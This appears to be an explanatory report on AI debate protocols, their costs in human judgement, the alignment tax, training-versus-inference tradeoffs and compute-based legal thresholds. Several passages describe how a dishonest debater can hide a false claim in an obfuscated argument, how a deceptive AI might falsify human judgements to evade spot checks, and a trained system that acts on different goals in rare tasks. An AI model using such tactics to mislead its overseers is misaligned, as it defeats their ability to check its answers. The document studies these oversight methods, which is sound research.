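The protocol uses a constant number of human judgements, 192·(150K)²·log 100. With the natural logarithm and K = 1, this is about 20 million, or 38 years of nonstop work at a minute each. The number is so large because the judge has to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point in the model's estimate. For a task with fewer than 20 million steps, having people carry out the whole task once would take less human judgement. It would also give the right answer at least two thirds of the time, while the protocol guarantees only three fifths. A computer-checked version of the proof uses somewhat different constants, and a tighter analysis might reduce them considerably.

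### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires the debaters to write out the whole argument. In a recursive debate, they expand only the branch they disagree about. This takes much less work, but a dishonest debater can exploit it. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor x, which is about as long as a 2,048-bit RSA modulus. If he challenges a range without a factor, Alice wins.

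In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a mistake, but neither can find it. Such arguments have come up in practice, in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last level.

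Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says Bob's estimate is too low, she has a 90% chance of being right by 0.1 and a 10% chance of being wrong by 0.9. Since her reward depends on the size of Bob's error, she gains nothing on average.

The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can also express doubt about true subclaims. Her argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cast little doubt on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the argument that most studies find this has ρ = 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10. If Alice has only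 unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol may reject it.

The guarantee becomes weaker as the tree gets deeper. An honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and eight levels, this is 1/262,144, which is a very faint signal to train on. Bob's computation can also be large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can hold Alice's unearned reward to η with a circuit of about

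q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²

gates, where q is the number of subclaims at each split and n is the length of the question. Each gate may consult Alice's model.

The paper treats q as a constant, but for q = 10 the factor 2^(3q) alone is about a billion. Answering all 100 million small questions in the ten-way tree described earlier would take fewer steps than this bound allows Bob. Splitting each question in two reduces the factor to 64, but the tree then needs 27 levels, which lowers Alice's guaranteed reward unless her argument is extremely stable. The formula is an upper bound, and a trained estimator might need far less computation.

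The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three other researchers found and corrected the error, and are now co-authors.

### Counting the judge's work

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the human effort in a debate by counting the bits the judge has to read. If a circuit of s gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, this takes 23 bits.

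Any function that depends on every bit of a million-bit input needs at least 20 queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that such an input requires around 20 however complex the problem, but the same method needs up to 63 if checking the debate takes a circuit of 10¹⁸ gates. Both figures are small, though the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open whether the number stays so low for debaters with realistic limits, or in debates between actual language models.

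A judge might also need only one AI. A theorem shows that one powerful but untrusted program can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class as for debate. Measured by complexity class, the second debater therefore adds nothing. But the theorem requires a mathematically precise problem, and it fails when the computation has to consult something nobody can fully specify, such as human judgement. The corresponding result for debate still holds in that case.

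In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for ways to use a single AI, because debate assumes that the two AIs are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. Their main protocols work when the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements changed. To change the answer, a dishonest AI has to falsify more than that fraction, so the judge can catch it with spot checks. If the fraction is 1%, checking 300 judgements at random would expose such an AI about 95% of the time. The protocols need further steps to verify the rest of the computation.

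Spot checks don't work if a single judgement can change the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas in contracts and laws. If a contract contains 10,000 clauses and one of them is ruinous, checking 300 at random would find it only 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people the same question could make many tasks less sensitive to individual errors, though this multiplies the human work.

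### The cost of reaching agreement

All these schemes rely on the quality of human judgement. Nayebi objects in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) that debate depends on exact verification by a correct and unbiased judge. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), also objects that doubly-efficient debate excludes tasks that an AI can do efficiently but can't justify in an argument short enough for people to check.

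Nayebi instead asks how much communication any scheme would need. In this model, N agents, some human and some AI, start with different beliefs and exchange messages until they nearly agree on M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. In the worst case, they have to exchange at least on the order of

M·N²·log(1/ε)

bits, where ε is the disagreement they can tolerate. Extra computing power doesn't reduce this number.

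With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, if the hidden constant is 1. Computers can exchange that much in about a second. A hundred people, each answering one yes-or-no question every ten seconds, would need 77 days without stopping to supply it.

Nayebi also gives a procedure that reaches agreement within on the order of

M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²)

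messages, where D is the largest number of states that a task can be in and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For one family of protocols, Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows in proportion to D and describes the two bounds as matching "up to an additive polynomial term". With the same numbers as before and δ = 0.01, that additive term is 10³¹ messages.

*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of this work, identifies the number of values as a more basic bottleneck than the number of agents, since people often don't need AI systems to agree with one another. It recommends giving AI systems small sets of values and concentrating tests on the situations where safety matters most. The bounds support keeping the set small, but a judge and an AI can efficiently agree on a false answer.

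### Experiments with real judges

Experiments suggest that the effect of a debate depends heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Human judges became more accurate, but the results for weaker AI models were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%. If debate had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4, a change that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the decline may not be real.

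The gap in ability between the judge and the debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For the same gap, debate succeeded most often, but the success rate in every game fell as the overseen system became stronger.

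## What a safer design may cost, and where the cost falls

Supervising a model through debate takes extra computation and hours of human judgement. Both are part of the alignment tax, the extra resources needed to make an AI system act as people intend. The size of this tax can determine whether anyone uses the safer design. It also matters whether developers need the extra resources once, while training the system, or every time the system does a task.

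### Linear and sublinear overhead

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, used terms from complexity theory to ask how large this cost would be. Suppose an unaligned system costs C. If an aligned system with the same abilities has linear overhead, its extra cost is a fixed share of C, such as 10%. If the overhead is sublinear, the extra cost shrinks towards zero as a share of C as C grows.

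Christiano guessed that the overhead was sublinear, but thought an aligned system could plausibly cost 0.1% more to run or 1,000% more. He was asking only about preventing failures in which an AI system ends up controlling a large share of all resources. Preventing ordinary accidents clearly costs something, but he thought it less obvious that preventing this kind of failure must. He added that convincing evidence of a high cost would be useful because it could help persuade AI researchers to coordinate.

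Knowing how fast the extra cost of a safer design grows is not enough to determine the cost of a particular system. Suppose the extra cost is 10⁶·√C, where C is the cost of the unaligned system. This is sublinear, but when C is 10⁸, the extra cost is 10¹⁰, or 100 times C. It equals C when C is 10¹² and is 1% of C when C is 10¹⁶. A linear overhead of 0.1% would be smaller for every C below 10¹⁸.

### Lost performance, development and delay

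Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the burden of alignment into three parts. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model aligned enough to release.

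Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra inference compute (the computation used to run a trained model) needed to restore it. If an aligned model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better result, this alignment tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, it makes three extra attempts on each of those, and the tax is 30%. The essay gives 40% for this case because it also counts the first attempt, which the unaligned model makes too.

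The performance tax can be negative, meaning that some alignment work makes a product better. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The comparison leaves out the usefulness lost when a model refuses legitimate requests.

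Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of a larger project. The delay also shrank from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three once the team could reuse its code and data. But Leike expects the existing methods to stop working when models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

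### When 10% decides which system people use

A performance tax of 10% does not show up in big-O notation, but Leike thinks it could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper provider.

The effect can also compound. Suppose two companies start with equal computing power and reinvest everything they earn in more of it. The company with the unaligned system doubles its computing power every year. The other company pays 10% more for the same work, so its computing power grows by a factor of 2/1.1, or about 1.8, each year. The first company has 2.6 times as much as the second after ten years and 117 times as much after 50. If the second company had paid the 10% only once, at the start, the gap would have stayed at 10%.

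A law that imposed the same tax on both companies would remove this disadvantage. The tax also matters less for AI systems that do alignment research, since their developers can share the results instead of competing. If this research cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a company might well accept. Leike thinks even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable, for example if the research had to find a lasting solution only once.

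The kind of competition determines which disadvantages of a safer design matter most. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares AI systems by performance, cost and the date they are ready. If the first AI to reach some level of ability could rapidly improve itself and overpower all the others, a project that finished 100 days late would lose, even if its system was twice as capable at half the price. If AI instead took over the economy gradually over several decades, a 100-day delay would hardly matter, but small differences in cost and performance would. In a long political struggle between powerful factions, each would want the most capable AI advisers and care much less about their price.

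So a safe system with high running costs might succeed in the first case, if it was ready in time, but fail in the second. Kokotajlo offers these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts.

### Paying the overhead in training

Christiano argued that an aligned system only a tenth as efficient as its rivals could still compete, because it could train an efficient system to do the work. Developers would bear the overhead during training, so customers wouldn't bear it again with every task.

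Training a new system on an aligned system's work saves more computation the more people use the new system. Suppose an unaligned system needs one unit of computation per task and the aligned one needs ten. The aligned system does a billion tasks as examples, using ten billion units, and a new system learns from them to do the same tasks for one unit each. Leaving aside the rest of its training, the examples add 1% to the computation per task if the new system does a trillion tasks, and 100% if it does ten billion. If it does only a billion, they add 1,000%, and it would have taken less computation to keep using the aligned system.

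The reply also assumes that an efficient aligned system is possible. If a design is safe because a person reads its reasoning or a second model checks each answer, developers can't do that checking in advance. If they trained a new model to give the same answers without writing out its reasoning, a person could no longer read that reasoning to check it.

The new system must also behave well in situations that the examples didn't cover. If it acts on different goals in one task in a million, a test of 1,000 tasks will probably miss the problem, but the system will act on those goals about a million times in a trillion tasks.

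Time can be an obstacle too. If "a tenth as efficient" means that the aligned system needs ten times as many processors, a rich developer can buy them. But if the system needs ten times as many serial steps, a three-month training project takes two and a half years, and rivals may release their own systems first. Developers might also have to repeat the process for every new generation of models, and Leike warns that the disadvantage would compound if the performance tax grew each time.

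The Go program AlphaGo Zero provides some evidence about how far training can replace inference. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search that ran the network thousands of times found better ones. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search, then repeated the process with the improved network. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that after 40 days the network was rated 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search. By the standard rating formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the version with search.

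Training therefore replaced much of the search, but far from all of it. Go's rules also determine who won, which gave the network a reliable signal to learn from. No comparable rule determines whether a system has the right goals. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory use this method successfully with language models.

### Exchanging training for inference

Even without a teacher, a model with less training can often match a better-trained one if it does more computation on each task. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists the largest exchanges of training for inference that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson found for several techniques in 2023. The table converts them into factors.

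| Technique | Factor in training | Factor in inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 | 5 |
| Removing parameters from a model | About 10 | About 10 |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40 | 40 |
| Making many attempts, when checking them is expensive | 10 | 28 |
| Making many attempts, when checking them is cheap | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last row means that a model trained with a thousandth of the compute can match another model's performance by using a million times as much compute for inference. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expect each technique to cut either training or inference compute about tenfold while increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold.

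More recent results for reasoning models are similar. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models that scored 70% on a set of difficult science questions. The better-trained models needed about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million. The article gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ only by a factor of 14.

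Token counts are also an imperfect measure of computation. A model with ten times as much training typically has about three times as many parameters, so each of its tokens takes about three times as much computation. The less-trained models' overhead would then be only about 4.5-fold when measured in operations rather than tokens.

How much extra inference can make up for less training also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, one trained with about nine times as much computation as the other. On a scientific programming test, extra tokens raised the larger model's score about five times as fast as the smaller one's. On a test of how well models use tools while talking to customers, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder tests. Scores also stopped rising after a certain number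 of tokens, so no amount of inference will make a small model match a large one at everything.

Developers have a financial reason to balance the computation they use for training against the computation they use for inference. In Epoch AI's example, a company uses 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. If using ten times as much on training lets it use a tenth as much on inference, it can use 10 units on each and get the same results with 20 units instead of 101. A company that expects many customers should therefore train its model for longer than a group that needs the model for only a few tasks.

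### Two designs that do the same tasks

Two hypothetical designs perform equally well, but one uses more training and the other uses more inference. Both run on computers that can do 10²⁴ operations a day.

| | Design X | Design Y |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for training | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Operations per task | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Training time | 1,000 days | 50 days |
| Tasks per day after training | 10 billion | 100 million |
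| Total operations for 5 billion tasks | 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Total operations for 10 trillion tasks | 2 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ |

X uses 20 times as much computation for training as Y but a hundredth as much for inference on each task, a tradeoff within the range of the techniques above. Y uses less computation in total up to about 96 billion tasks, and X uses less beyond that.

The designs differ greatly in how much they can do on their first day. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference, the computers that trained it can run only a hundredth as many copies. If X and Y each made one dangerous mistake in every ten million tasks, X would make 1,000 a day and Y would make ten. The first version of Y to match human workers might also cost more than they do, in which case researchers and governments could study it before it transformed the economy. But Y would be ready 950 days earlier,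 which could be decisive in Kokotajlo's first scenario.

Stealing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would also save a thief 10²⁷ operations with X but only 5 × 10²⁵ with Y, and the thief would still need computing power for inference. On a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the thief could do ten tasks a second with X but only one every ten seconds with Y. Y's slower speed would seriously hinder an attempt to defraud millions of people. But a thief who needed only 1,000 good answers about making a biological weapon could get them in 100 seconds with X and in less than three hours with Y.

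Ord reaches a similar conclusion about stolen and published model weights. Greater reliance on inference makes the weights somewhat less valuable to anyone who wants to use a model at large scale. But it could increase the risk from people who need high performance on only a few tasks, because more models could reach the level they need.

### Legal thresholds for training compute

Some laws base extra oversight of models on training compute. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It therefore covers X but not Y. X's developer must publish a report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish a plan for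 managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from using the model internally. Y's developer has none of these duties unless it has another model above the threshold.

The European Union's threshold is lower. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so it covers both designs.

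A design with still less training might escape both laws. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that matches one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference. This roughly follows a rule of thumb from an earlier version of the work, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), that multiplying inference by 10 has the same effect as multiplying training by about 5 (10^0.7).

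Ruiloba Portilla is less worried about this example, and disagrees with Ord about how far inference can replace training before performance levels off. The exchange rate isn't in dispute, since using 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute to save one in training is almost the same as Ord's rule (1/1.4 is about 0.7). Epoch AI says that the exchange often works over a few orders of magnitude. Y needs to make up only a factor of 20 in training, so California's threshold could miss it even if Ord's thousandfold example were impossible.

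A threshold on training compute can also penalise a developer for using extra training compute to align its model. Suppose two companies each use 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and one of them uses another 10% to align it. That company's total is 1.045 × 10²⁶, so California's law covers its model but not the unaligned one.

Legislators could count inference as well, but Forethought objects that the law would then depend on how people used a model, not only on the model itself. Legislators could instead add a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from a lot of inference, though this would complicate the rules. Regulators could also test what models can do with plenty of inference. According to Ord, the EU can already designate models for oversight because of their capabilities, while California can't under SB 53.

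Both thresholds can change. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that the law has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, so its definitions may influence rules elsewhere. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as technology changes. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so, even though tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Enforcement began in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

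A company could also keep its most capable model for internal use, including training other models. Ord worried that the EU's rules would apply only once a company put a model on the European market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the rules may still cover models that companies never release.

### What falling costs change

Differences in running costs may matter less as AI gets cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. If Y's costs fell at that rate, Y would cost as much per task in about 13 months as X does today.

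The estimate is very uncertain. Another way of averaging the same data gives a factor of 32,000 a year, or 27 without one unusual group of results. Capacity has grown more slowly than prices have fallen. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, Y would need about three years to do as many tasks a day as X can do now.

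Lower costs can bring a safer design within a fixed budget, but they also make stolen weights cheaper to use. They don't necessarily help the safer design compete. If both X and Y became 73 times cheaper, Y would still cost 100 times as much per task as X. The estimate tracks the cheapest model at each level of performance, which is often a new model. A safer design therefore gets cheaper at this rate only if its developers can use the same improvements.

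Human oversight is unlikely to get cheaper as quickly as computing, so oversight's share of a task's cost grows, just as its share of the delay grows when programs get faster. If a task takes $1 of computing and 10 cents of human review, and computing becomes 73 times cheaper, a competitor that skips the review can do the task for about an eighth of the price.
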